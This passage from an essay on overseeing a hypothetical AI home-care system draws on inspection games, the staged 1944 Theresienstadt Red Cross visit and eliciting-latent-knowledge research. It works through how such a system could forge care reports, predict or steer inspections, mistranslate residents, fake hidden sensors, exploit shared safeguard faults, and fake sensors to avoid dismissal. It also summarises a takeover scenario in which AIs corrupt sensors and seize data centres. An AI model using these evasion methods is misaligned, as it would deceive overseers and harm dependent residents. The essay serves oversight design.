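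The approximation replaces each $N-i$ with their average. If the inspector will accept a miss probability of $\beta$, solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right)\left(N-\frac{d-1}{2}\right).$$

If 50 of 1,000 households are falsified and she accepts a 5% chance of missing them all, she needs $0.0582 \times 975.5$, or 57 visits. With 10 falsified households she would need 258 visits, and with only one she would need 950. Random visits are therefore much better at exposing widespread falsification than at finding one sick woman.

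The assumption that a visit always exposes a falsified record is optimistic. Suppose the inspector recognises only one falsified household in five, because the others look fine on the day. Each visit then has a 1% chance of exposing anything, and the chance that all 57 find nothing is about $0.99^{57} \approx 0.56$. Her chance of finding any falsified household falls from 95% to about 44%, and she would need about 290 visits to get back to 95%. If the other four in five are staged too well for any visitor to notice, even visiting every home would leave 40 of the 50 undiscovered. It may be better to spend money on longer visits by people who know what neglect looks like than on more visits.

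### Why visits must be unpredictable

The sampling formula assumes that the falsified households are placed independently of the inspector's plans, but a system that can predict her visits will falsify records elsewhere. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps a legal obligation, and that party plans any violation strategically. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the general problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, with uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance as well as arms control.

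In the earlier figures for household 212, the system loses 400 units by providing proper care, 5 by forging a report, and a further 5,000 if the forgery is caught. Suppose a forgery is caught if and only if an inspector visits the home. If each home has a chance $q$ of a visit this month, the system loses $5 + 5{,}000q$ on average by forging, which exceeds 400 once $q$ is above 7.9%. Visiting 80 of the 1,000 homes at random each month is therefore enough to make forging the worse choice in all of them. If the inspector visits 80 a month in alphabetical order, the system can provide proper care in the 80 homes that are due and forge reports for the other 920 without being caught.

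Random visits also create a problem for the municipality. If the system is honest everywhere, the visits find nothing, so the municipality is tempted to stop paying for them, and forging becomes worthwhile again. Suppose a visit costs the municipality 50 units and exposing a forged report is worth 1,000. The municipality will want to keep visiting only while at least 5% of the reports are forged, so in the long run the system can get away with forging about that many. The municipality can do better by committing in advance. If the contract requires 80 random visits a month, whatever earlier visits found, the system has no reason to forge. This is politically difficult because officials will have to defend a budget for visits that almost never find anything.

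The system can also predict visits from their timing. If the contract provides for one visit to each household per calendar year and the inspector comes in February, the system can infer that nobody will return before January. She should make a new random draw from all the homes each month, including those she has just visited.

These calculations also depend on the inspector's skill. If she recognises only one falsified household in five, the municipality has to visit 395 homes a month to deter forging, which is probably too many. It could raise the penalty instead, provided that the prospect of a larger penalty changes the system's behaviour.

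### What changes during an inspection

A surprise inspection can change what the inspectors came to observe. For example, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects each one without warning every 18 to 36 months. According to AcademyHealth, a health research organisation, the inspection takes a week, employees know when it is happening, and hospitals often train them in "survey readiness".

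*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compares Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, using data from 2008 to 2012. Within 30 days, 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks had died, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks. The adjusted gap was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points.

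The hospitals did not choose their inspection dates, and the patients and their procedures were similar in both groups. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random 1,000 times, the real difference was larger than 99.5% of the shuffled differences. But the confidence interval nearly reaches zero, and nobody observed what the staff did differently. Infections and other safety measures showed no significant change. *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's account for Harvard Medical School, reports that the researchers suspect clinicians were more vigilant, because the fall in deaths does not seem related to anything inspectors focus on.

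The improved care was real, and some patients probably lived because inspectors were in the building, but the hospitals did not keep it up afterwards. An inspector who judged a hospital by that week alone would overestimate how well it treats patients for the rest of the year. The sensible response for the municipality is to use visits to check the monitor's records of earlier weeks, because a system that improves its care when the inspector arrives can't change the care it has already given. She can ask what the household ate last Tuesday, for example, and compare the answer with the stored footage.

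Inspections of prisons and police stations are closer to the household case in one respect, because the people inside depend on the people being inspected. Richard Carver and Lisa Handley studied the prevention of torture in 16 countries from 1985 to 2014. The Association for the Prevention of Torture commissioned the research, and its summary, *Does torture prevention work?*, reports that unannounced visits and private interviews with detainees reduce torture. The most effective measures were those applied from the first moments of detention, such as letting the person see a lawyer and telling the family.

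The evidence is weaker than the word "reduce" suggests. Petersen points out in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* that the researchers correlated each group of measures with a torture score but did not analyse how the measures affect one another. Countries that admit inspectors may also let detainees see lawyers, and the correlations can't separate the effects of the two. The score also left out ill-treatment short of torture, and neglect of that kind is the more likely danger in a household.

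Even so, the finding about families suggests a cheap addition to the municipality's inspections. If a daughter or family doctor knows from the first day that a resident is in the scheme, and may visit whenever she likes, she can check on the household system at times nobody else controls.

### Phoning farmers in Telangana

Visits are expensive, so it would help if phone calls could replace some of them. In 2018 the Indian state of Telangana set out to give 5.7 million farmers about $0.9 billion before the monsoon. Local agricultural officers handed out the money in paper cheques at village meetings. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, randomly chose 122 of the 498 officers and had the state's commissioner of agriculture tell them that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers. The callers would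 ask whether and when each cheque had arrived and whether anyone had demanded a bribe, and the officers' superiors would see the results.

The researchers measured the effect with bank records, which did not depend on the officers or the callers. Among farmers whose officers did not expect calls, 83% eventually cashed a cheque. The share was 1.3 percentage points higher when officers expected calls, so 7.8% fewer farmers went without their money. Each extra dollar delivered cost 3.6 cents. Farmers with the smallest holdings gained about twice as much as the average.

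The improvement came from officers expecting the calls, because farmers had already cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash by the time the first reports on the officers' performance arrived. The officers also had no bonus at stake, though they may have cared how they looked to superiors and colleagues. A household system might also respond to the prospect of calls if its owners used the answers to decide whether to keep it.

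Calling people can reveal problems they wouldn't complain about. India's subsidised food programme serves hundreds of millions of people, and by one estimate 32% of the food never reaches them. Yet Muralidharan and colleagues note that the programme registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016, and suggest that people may not think complaining would help. A municipality that receives no calls to its complaints number would therefore be unwise to assume that its residents are satisfied.

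The farmers' answers matched the bank records 88.6% of the time. Muralidharan and colleagues consider this accurate enough for deciding which officers need prompting, but perhaps not for serious decisions about someone's job without several rounds of calls. By the same standard, one resident's statement that no nurse came should lead to a visit before any penalty.

Only 61% of the farmers had a phone number in the government's land registry, and callers completed interviews with 47.8% of those they tried, so a single round of calls could reach fewer than a third of all farmers. The officers do not seem to have neglected farmers without phones, probably because they handed out cheques to a whole village at once. A household system, however, treats each home separately and would be able to identify residents who never answer the phone. It might also manage residents' phones, in which case the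 call centre could not be sure who had answered. A visit confirms who is answering, so the municipality could call many residents and visit a random sample of those it had called, as well as those it could not reach.

### Theresienstadt, June 1944

A visit can also mislead more than a camera would, because readers give weight to the word of someone who was there. On 23 June 1944, Maurice Rossel, a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), inspected Theresienstadt, a fortress town in occupied Czechoslovakia where the Nazis held deported Jews. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Theresienstadt Red Cross visit photographs*, the Nazis staged the visit to help cover up the mass murder of Europe's Jews.

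#### What the SS prepared

The ICRC had been asking for access since September 1942. ICRC's *Theresienstadt 1944*, which draws on the organisation's archives, describes 22 months of negotiation, during which the German authorities postponed the visit five times between autumn 1943 and summer 1944. They gave permission on 19 June, four days before Rossel arrived. They had therefore chosen the date and had months to prepare.

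The preparations included a new lawn and rose bushes on the main square, shops, cafés, a bandstand and a playground, according to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*. There was also a school where no lesson ever took place and a bank that issued worthless notes. The SS made prisoners repair the streets and redecorate dormitories, especially ground-floor rooms along the planned route, and officials checked the route several times. On the day, prisoners had to wear their best clothes, and disabled people were forbidden to go outside.

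The SS had deported 7,500 people to Auschwitz in May to make the town look less crowded, so visitors in June could not see them.

#### What Rossel did not see or hear

Rossel had about three months' practical experience as a delegate and had never dealt with civilian prisoners of the Nazis. SS officials stayed with him throughout. The ICRC states that the only inhabitant he could speak to was Paul Eppstein, the Jewish elder, who gave a welcome speech. Two Danish officials were also on the tour, and according to holocaust.cz the delegates could talk to Danish prisoners but effectively not to other Jews. Eppstein also had to give the visitors false figures on population, deaths and food rations. *Maurice Rossel*, Oorlogsbronnen's summary of a 1979 interview with Rossel by the film director Claude Lanzmann, says he was not allowed to see a nearby camp for "common prisoners".

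The most serious gap in the Theresienstadt visit was the lack of private interviews. The ICRC normally announced its visits to prisoner-of-war camps, so commandants there also had time to prepare. It relied on private conversations with prisoners to correct for this and normally insisted on having them, but it visited Theresienstadt on the host's terms, without them.

#### What he reported

Rossel described housing, food and medical care under the same headings as in a report on a prisoner-of-war camp, and found conditions acceptable. Lanzmann's interview suggests that his only criticism was of overcrowding. According to holocaust.cz, he wrote that Theresienstadt was a "final camp" from which people were not normally sent elsewhere. This was already false, because the Nazis had deported prisoners from there the month before. That autumn they deported more than 18,000 more to Auschwitz.

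Historians and witnesses disagree about whether Rossel believed what he saw. According to the ICRC's historical account, he did not. The evidence it gives is his repeated expressions of astonishment in the report, his sarcastic remarks to his escorts and some of his 38 photographs. Five show a fire brigade drill, and in another, many members of a concert audience are looking towards the camera instead of the orchestra. Rossel told Lanzmann that he had taken the place for a camp for privileged Jews, and that he stood by his report. The photographs are weak evidence, since people often look at a photographer. Rossel's memory is not much better, because the archives contradict several dates he gave.

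His private opinion made little difference to readers of the report because he believed that such reports should be objective and leave out his suspicions. A reader could have detected them only from his tone. The report also looked like any other ICRC report, although the part of the procedure that normally exposed deception had not taken place. A household inspector should begin her report with the restrictions on her visit, including which rooms stayed locked, whom she could not see alone, and who came with her.

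The ICRC did not publish his impressions. Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt* describes a September 1944 message in which an American official explained that the organisation withheld them because it feared that Germany would use them as propaganda and that offending the Nazis would end its access to other camps. The second fear gave Germany leverage over the inspectors. METR's investigators acknowledged a much milder form of this pressure at OpenAI, where they knew that a harsh report might discourage later invitations. Inspectors face less of this pressure if a contract that the monitored party can't cancel already gives them the right to the next visit.

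### When the inspector needs the system's help

An inspector who is formally independent may still depend on the monitored system to do her work. Rossel told Lanzmann that German military escorts took delegates to the prisoner-of-war camps and led them to the right people inside. In the municipality, the AI system could play a similar role by booking the inspector's car, providing a map or translating for her.

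The inspector's dependence on the system for her list of addresses is the easiest to miss. If she draws her 57 homes from a list that the household system maintains, she can't draw a home that the system has left off, but the sampling formula will still give a 95% chance of success. She should compile the list from records that the system doesn't keep, such as property tax records or the municipality's own enrolment forms.

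Transport can reveal her destination. Suppose the system books her cars and learns where she is going before four visits out of five, early enough to warm a bedroom and send a nurse. It will then look good on all of those visits, and she will again recognise only one falsified household in five and have a 44% chance of finding anything. She could take a taxi, or draw the address only when she is already in the neighbourhood.

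Translation is harder to replace. A resident might say in Vietnamese that nobody has come for three days, and the household system might translate this as "somebody came three days ago." An inspector who speaks only English could not notice the error. She should bring an interpreter whom the system did not choose, or record the conversation on her own device and have a second person translate part of it later. The system's written notes have the same weakness. If they describe a resident as having dementia and often inventing complaints, she needs to confirm this with the resident's doctor before discounting anything the resident says.

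### What residents can tell an inspector

Residents know things that no visitor can observe in an hour, but they have to be willing to say them. The woman in household 212 gets her food and heart medicine from the system she would be complaining about. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *The role of inspection in preventing torture* argues that monitors need unhampered access to detainees and that detainees need protection from reprisals for speaking to them. Both are difficult to provide in a monitored home. If the living room has a microphone, shutting the door does not make the conversation private, so the inspector may have to ask the resident to come for a walk. A resident who cannot leave her bed needs a way to switch the devices off during the visit.

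It also helps if the way an interview is conducted doesn't show the system what the resident said. If the inspector talks to everyone on a staircase for the same length of time, the system can't tell who complained from how long she stayed at each door. A few weeks later she can go back to the people who complained and check that their deliveries have not become slower or worse.

Survey researchers have a further method, randomised response, which protects people even from the person asking. The inspector asks, "Has anyone discouraged you from complaining?" The resident secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" from any one person proves nothing, but the total is informative. If a fraction $t$ of residents have been discouraged, the expected share of "yes" answers is

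$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}t.$$

If 560 of 1,000 residents say yes, $t$ is about 12%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With only 200 residents, the margin would be about 14 points, so an estimate of 12% could easily be due to chance. The protection makes the estimate less precise, and it doesn't reassure a resident who thinks a camera can see the coin.

An inspector who hears no complaints should ask whether people feel free to talk. Rossel recalled that nobody at Theresienstadt gave him any sign that something was wrong, though somebody had in every other camp. He put this down to passivity, but fear is a better explanation for people under SS escort. In ordinary life, some people will always complain to a sympathetic visitor about something, even if it is only the food. If one resident in twenty normally does so, 57 private interviews would pass without a complaint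 only about 5% of the time.

Some residents will give a misleading picture even though they are neither afraid nor lying. A system that has looked after a man for five years has influenced what he eats, whom he sees and what he expects. If it has gradually discouraged him from going out, he may sincerely say that he prefers to stay in. A private interview does not help, because he would give the same answer to anyone.

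The inspector can learn more by asking the person monitored about facts than about satisfaction. His answer to "When did you last speak to your brother?" is harder for the system to influence than his answer to "Are you happy with your social life?" She can compare his answers with what he said before he joined the scheme, and with those of similar people who are still on the waiting list. She could also arrange for him to spend a few afternoons at a club and ask again afterwards.

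None of this proves that the system manipulated him. People's wishes change for good reasons, and a man of 85 may be right to prefer a warm room to a bus journey. A fair test is whether he has had a real chance to try the alternative and go back to it. If he has not, the inspector should record separately that he is content and that he has not had that chance, and let the assessors decide how much weight to give each.

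### Harms that no visit shows

Some harms can't be seen at any single site. The hospital study found a difference of about one death in every 830 admissions, and detecting it required data from 1.7 million admissions, so an inspector at a bedside could not have seen it. The household system might likewise save money by calling doctors slightly later than it should, and each delay would look reasonable to a visitor who asked about it.

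Suppose the delays raise the number of deaths among the residents from 20 a year to 25. Chance typically changes a figure of that size by four or five from one year to the next, so the municipality could not tell whether the delays were responsible. If 50 similar towns used the same system and pooled their records, deaths would rise from 1,000 to 1,250, while chance would typically change the total by only about 32. Somebody has to collect those figures from death registers, since the system might record every death as unavoidable.

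A visitor also meets only the people who are still there. Residents who did badly may have died, gone into hospital or left the scheme, and other households may have taken their place. If 60 of last year's 1,000 households have gone, an inspector who samples from this year's list cannot select any of them. She should start from last year's list and find out what happened to each household, asking relatives, hospitals and the civil registry about the people she can no longer visit.

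## Whether outside monitoring holds against a far more capable system

Audits and home visits work because people can recognise a deception once they look in the right place. An inspector who opens a cupboard can see that it is bare. A household system far more capable than she is might deceive her in ways she would not recognise even with the evidence in front of her. It might also find weaknesses in the monitor that nobody had thought to protect. Dividing control among outside organisations would then stop only the deceptions that people had anticipated.

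After separation, the system no longer has the passwords to the archive, but it still acts every day in the homes that the monitor measures and talks to the residents who answer the survey. The people protecting the monitor have to close every route from those actions to the score. If the system finds one they missed, the reports stay good and nobody gets a warning.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues develop this argument with the example of a diamond vault, the SmartVault. The vault has cameras and many devices that can stop a thief, but its owner doesn't know how to operate them together, so an AI does. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show afterwards. People rate examples of predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search chooses the actions with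 the best predicted rating.

The owner can understand a simple plan, such as closing a door when a thief approaches. He can't understand a plan that coordinates hundreds of devices, so he has to judge it by its predicted footage. If one plan stops the thief and another puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predicted footage looks the same, so he rates them equally.

The obvious remedy is to install more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to set up many independent sensors, but they give two reasons not to rely on them. First, sensors may stop protecting the diamond once the AI's plans become sophisticated enough, so success with earlier systems doesn't guarantee success with the next one. Second, an owner who needs ever more sensors to protect the diamond from his own security system is already in a dangerous position,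 because that system is searching for plans to fool him and withholding what it knows about them.

An operator could refuse to use any AI whose plans they cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the risk, but worry that such systems will be so effective that somebody will deploy them anyway.

They reject a method as soon as they can describe one consistent situation in which it would fail, however unlikely. This is a reasonable standard for a permanent solution, because a method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after AI becomes able to, which might leave no time to invent another. A municipality choosing a monitor for the next two years can settle for less, provided it does not treat good results in those years as evidence that the monitor would work on a much stronger system.

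### Extra sensors and later experiments

Several researchers have proposed catching a far more capable system with measurements it does not expect. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how each proposal could fail. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows.

The simplest proposal is to hide some sensors. The municipality might put a vibration sensor under the kitchen floor of household 212 and never use it for scoring. If the camera shows someone cooking but the floor is still, somebody should visit. But a capable system may notice the sensor, or guess its likely location from the municipality's past behaviour. The guess does not have to be exact, because the system can work out what any plausible sensor would record and what a person would conclude from all the readings together.

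Another proposal is to ask a model what sensors that do not exist would have shown. Engineers would place real sensors at random and train the model to predict each one's readings from a description of the device and its position. The municipality could then ask what a camera inside a closed cupboard would have recorded. But every description in training belonged to a real sensor. If the model has learned that there is no camera in the cupboard, it may treat the description as a sign that something odd has happened to its data and give an answer unrelated to the cupboard. Even if the model handles imaginary sensors well, the method has a problem if the household system finds and alters every sensor in the home. The system would have altered a camera in the cupboard too, so the altered picture is arguably the correct answer.

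People could also run a new experiment after seeing a system's results. For example, a second AI might help the vault's owner build an X-ray machine that shows the room to be empty. This fails if the first AI has altered the screen where he reads the X-ray. It also fails if the second AI can design an "experiment" that creates signs of tampering where there were none, because a positive result would then prove nothing.

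One answer is to look for the shortest experiment that produces suspicious readings, on the assumption that exposing real tampering takes less work than faking it. The Alignment Research Center gives a numerical counterexample. Suppose it takes an experiment of $N$ steps to expose $10N + 100$ steps of tampering. Exposing 200 steps of tampering then takes 10 steps, but exposing a more thorough 2,100 steps takes 200. If someone could fake the signs of tampering in an untouched room in little more than 100 steps, the thoroughly altered room would look safer than the untouched one.

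Another idea is to study visible attempts at tampering and reject any plan that resembles them. This would miss a plan that works only if every step is exact. In an extreme example, an AI begins by installing a device that shuts the AI down if it departs from its next 50,000 planned actions. Any slightly different plan would then lead to a shutdown without tampering, so people would have no visible attempt to compare with the original plan.

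The Alignment Research Center claims that these failures are possible but does not estimate how likely they are. In one of its examples, an army of tiny machines replaces everything in a room with copies that behave correctly, including an egg that has a yolk when somebody breaks it. This example refutes the claim that extra sensors always work, but it is a poor reason to leave out the floor sensor, which is inexpensive and would expose many simpler deceptions.

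### Why faking every sensor may not pay

The post *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* defends hidden sensors by asking what the system would gain from fooling them. Let $V$ be the readings that determine the score, $H$ the hidden readings and $u$ the score. The system chooses the plan

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[u(V) \mid do(a)\big],$$

where $do(a)$ means that it carries out plan $a$. The hidden readings do not appear in the formula. Two plans that lead to the same $V$ are equally good to the system, whatever they do to $H$. If faking $H$ uses anything that could improve $V$ or make it more secure, the system will leave $H$ alone.

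Suppose the household system needs 5 units of effort to fake the kitchen camera and another 20 to fake the floor sensor. The floor sensor does not affect the system's score, so the system has no reason to fake it. The municipality then detects the deception because the camera shows someone cooking while the floor sensor registers no movement.

The argument depends on the system gaining nothing from $H$. If a municipality dismisses the system whenever the two readings disagree, a system that knows this rule and wants to stay in place has a reason to fake both. The municipality then has to keep the rule secret, because it can no longer rely on the system being indifferent to $H$.

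#### How the check wears out

Readers of the post pointed out that developers can use a hidden sensor only a few times before it stops being informative. If developers keep changing a system until the discrepancy disappears, they may end up with one that fools the hidden sensor too.

An invented example shows how fast this can happen. A developer's training method is equally likely to be good or bad. The table gives the chance of each kind of system under a good method and under a bad one.

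| Kind of system | Good method | Bad method | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 10% | Passes |
| Fakes only the visible sensors | 8% | 70% | Fails |
| Fakes all the sensors | 2% | 20% | Passes |

If the first system passes, the chance that it is honest is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.92 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.50}{0.61} \approx 82\%.$$

If the first system fails the check and the developer trains another in the same way, a new system that passes has only a 50% chance of being honest, because the earlier failure was evidence that the training method is bad. After three failures, the chance is about 34%. The developer should therefore change methods after a failed check, and the municipality should ask how many systems failed before the one it is buying.

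#### One screen in front of two cameras

The system may also fool a hidden sensor without intending to. One reader described two identical ceiling cameras, only one of which counts towards the score. A screen some distance below them fools both, although the system had a reason to fool only one. Another reader added that the problem gets worse with more visible cameras, because faking the scene becomes easier than faking each camera separately. This is a further reason to pair a camera with a different kind of instrument, such as the floor sensor.

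Old readings can serve the same purpose. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief doesn't know about, a faked picture will show a perfect stone, and comparing it with earlier footage will expose the fake. This works only if somebody recorded the real diamond before the faking began.

#### Making tampering harder than the job

A monitor can work if deceiving it is harder than doing the job properly, even if deception is still possible. Making deception that hard may be possible even against a very capable system, because defenders can use other AI systems against it. ARC adds that many of the most frightening plans involve building a separate agent to do the tampering, and people can watch for attempts to build one.

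Cryptography can make the footage even harder to fake. A tag inside the diamond could hold a secret key and answer a new random challenge in every frame of video. A thief would then need to extract the key or reroute the tag's signal in the fraction of a second between two frames.

Such methods work better for monitoring a diamond in a vault than for monitoring a person's wellbeing. The diamond is one object in one place, and a tag can identify it, but nobody can tag companionship or the absence of pain. Hardening will therefore protect some parts of a wellbeing score much better than others. It could make the record of delivered medicine very hard to forge while doing little to protect the survey.

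### A good record before a sudden failure

ARC warns that repeated hardening can work for a long time and then fail abruptly. This can happen because people fix only the weaknesses they notice. Suppose there are 100 ways to falsify the household scores, and people would eventually notice 90 of them. Each time an auditor catches one, the municipality closes it. After some years all 90 are closed and the auditors report no incidents, even though the ten ways nobody would notice still work.

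The system may not yet be able to use any of the ten. In that case it does look after people, because helping them is the easiest way for it to get a good score. If an upgrade makes one of the ten usable, the system could start forging reports in every home within the same week.

In 2021 Paul Christiano wrote a fictional account of this happening to a whole economy. AI systems run factories, investment funds and armies, and people judge them by results because they can no longer follow how the work is done. The early failures are embarrassing but fixable. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the messages coming out of it so that everything appears fine.

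People in the story respond sensibly by penalising any report that later turns out to be false, auditing the auditors, and adding satellites and hundreds of cameras. The AI systems learn to avoid doing anything people would eventually discover, and for years most people become healthier and better off.

Over the same years, people lose control of the monitoring. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, notes that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it well, but that AI is likely to take over deployment too. In the story, machines end up building the sensors, the communications and the systems of accountability. Watchdog AIs can always produce something alarming, and people can't tell the real dangers from the invented ones. Eventually machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and fill the records with good news.

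Christiano did not present this as the most likely future. He expected alignment to be easier than in the story, society to handle AI less competently, and the outcome to be better. The story's ending also depends on a strong assumption, that an auditing AI could not explain the danger in terms people could check. Otherwise the AI could expose the plan, and would have a reason to, since people would reward it.

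Given that assumption, the municipality could measure how well its staff understand the scores. Once a year, it could choose ten scores at random and ask staff to trace each one back to the home without help from any AI. If they manage this for nine scores one year and four the next, they are losing that understanding, even if every score was correct.

### Getting the model to report what it knows

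Christiano and colleagues would prefer to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. It can predict what a tampered camera will show only if its calculations represent the tampering in some way. If people could get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how it worked and without installing more sensors than the system could fake.

The first idea is to train a "reporter", which is added to the predictor and answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would train the reporter on situations they fully understand, including some with clumsy tampering, and hope that it also answers honestly when they don't know what happened.

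This is difficult because two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and translates it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the plan, and reports that. The two behave as follows when asked whether the woman in household 212 took her medicine.

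| Situation | Did she take it? | What people would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, honest record | Yes | She did | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training, clumsy forgery | No | She did not | "No" | "No" |
| Later, a forgery nobody can recognise | No | She did | "No" | "Yes" |

Training can't separate the two reporters if their answers differ only in the last row. If the people labelling the examples make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

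#### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues tried to build training examples that a reporter simulating a human observer would get wrong. For instance, one person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the example herself. If the camera software has 100 weaknesses and she uses the ninth, the observer may check three others and see nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer will answer incorrectly. But a reporter that simulates a more patient observer, who checks all 100, will answer correctly and still fail when the AI uses a weakness that humans can't understand.

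Christiano and colleagues also tried penalising the simulator for its structure. A penalty for complexity might favour the translator, which needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, over the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary grows if the predictor uses unfamiliar concepts. If it represents a room as atoms, for example, the dictionary needs a long entry for "person". They saw more hope in penalising computation time, since the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they could not guarantee that this would be enough.

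#### A formal result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem with causal influence diagrams. They distinguish truthfulness from honesty. If a question asks for the value of $Y$, an answer $D$ is truthful when $D = Y$. It is honest when it is the most probable value given what the AI believes:

$$D \in \arg\max_y \; P_A(Y = y \mid o),$$

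where $o$ is what the AI observes and $P_A$ gives the probabilities in its own model of the world. If the woman's dispenser released a tablet and she hid it under her pillow, a system that says she probably took it is honest but wrong.

The first, encouraging result is that in suitable environments, an AI with enough capability and information gives the same answers whether it is being honest or truthful. Rewarding correct answers therefore also rewards honesty.

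The next two concern the evaluator, meaning whoever marks the answers during training. If the evaluator makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every AI that performs optimally in training will predict the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. For example, if the evaluator always counts a released tablet as swallowed, the AI scores highest by doing the same, even when it knows about the pillow.

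The main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not distinguish among AI systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

The paper's title is stronger than this theorem, which shows that such training cannot guarantee honesty but not how often the training would produce it. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that do have a preference, for example because they examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the hard case of a predictor that represents the world in terms of atoms. They don't propose a solution.

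The result about learnable mistakes gives the municipality a reason to separate control of the monitor from the system, even if the municipality hopes to question the system directly. If the people who grade the system's answers get their facts from records that the system maintains, the system will also learn to repeat the mistakes in those records.

#### Asking whether a reading has its usual cause

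The Alignment Research Center later proposed a different approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which is to explain why a model normally predicts a diamond on camera and then test whether that explanation still holds for a new plan. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same diamond. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason. With this test, nobody would have to know in advance what kind of tampering to look for. The probes that Roger and colleagues tested were a practical attempt at something similar.

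The approach needs a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC did not yet have. It also needs a way to find explanations inside large models, which ARC thought might be impossible. Finally, the two causes must produce a difference that an efficient test can detect.

ARC uses a test for prime numbers to illustrate how this could fail. If $n$ is prime, then $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$, for every whole number $a$. The number 561 also passes this test for every $a$, although it is not prime ($561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$). It passes for a different reason, a coincidence among its factors, and someone who knew only this test could not tell the two reasons apart. Mathematicians have since found better tests, and ARC knew of no clear case in which two different causes are impossible to tell apart efficiently. Even so, ARC saw only about a 20% chance that the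 general claim is true in a form strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

### One fault behind four safeguards

No single method is certain to work, so the natural response is to combine several. Suppose the municipality uses signed sensor records, comparisons with outside records, an independent auditor and random home visits, and each misses 10% of deceptions. If the misses are independent, all four miss a given deception with probability $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000.

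Now suppose the household system maintains a piece of software that all four use. The software checks the signatures, matches the outside records, draws the auditor's sample and prints the inspector's list of addresses. A fault in it makes all four safeguards miss a deception at once, and this happens for 5% of deceptions, which is half of each safeguard's miss rate. Let $x$ be the chance that a safeguard misses a deception for its own reasons when the shared fault is absent. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so

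$$0.05 + 0.95x = 0.10, \qquad x \approx 0.053,$$

and the chance that all four miss is

$$0.05 + 0.95x^4 \approx 5.0\%.$$

Together, the safeguards are about 500 times worse than they looked, although none performs worse in its own tests. Adding a fifth safeguard that uses the same software would leave the failure rate at 5%. Choosing addresses for the home visits from a paper register instead of the software would reduce it to about 0.5%, because a deception would then have to exploit the shared fault and separately fool the inspector.

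These figures assume the system doesn't know which deceptions the safeguards miss. A capable system that learned to identify the 5% that all four miss could use only those, and the safeguards would catch none. The municipality should therefore look for weaknesses its safeguards share before it buys another one.

### Someone who can act on bad news

Even a monitor that reports every deception is useful only while the municipality can still correct or replace the system. The municipality could lose that ability without any dramatic event. If the nurses have found other jobs and only the household system holds 1,000 medicine schedules, officials could read an alarming report and still have no safe way to remove the system. The Alignment Research Center similarly notes that detecting misbehaviour gives people a chance to shut a system down, but that this is inadequate if even a temporary shutdown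 would cause a catastrophe.

#### Before control is lost

Separation can help most if the municipality sets it up while it still has a choice. The municipality can record how people live before the system arrives, so that later comparisons have a real baseline. It can also keep a second operator under contract and rehearse switching to it, for example by having that operator run a different 50 homes for a week every three months. Each rehearsal also gives residents a week with carers who have no reason to hide anything.

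The municipality should also decide in advance which findings would suspend the system. If officials wait for a crisis to decide, they will hear the system's own explanation first, and a very capable system may explain almost anything convincingly. A rule such as "after two contradicted records in one month, the second operator takes over the district" leaves less to argue about. The rule will sometimes suspend an honest system because of a faulty sensor, which is acceptable only if the second operator is good at the job.

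#### After control is lost

Once nobody can penalize the system, $L$ in the earlier inequality falls to zero, and only the effort of forging a report deters it. Even with an outside contractor running the monitor, forging a report for household 212 takes 50 units of effort while helping the household takes 400, so the system now forges the report.

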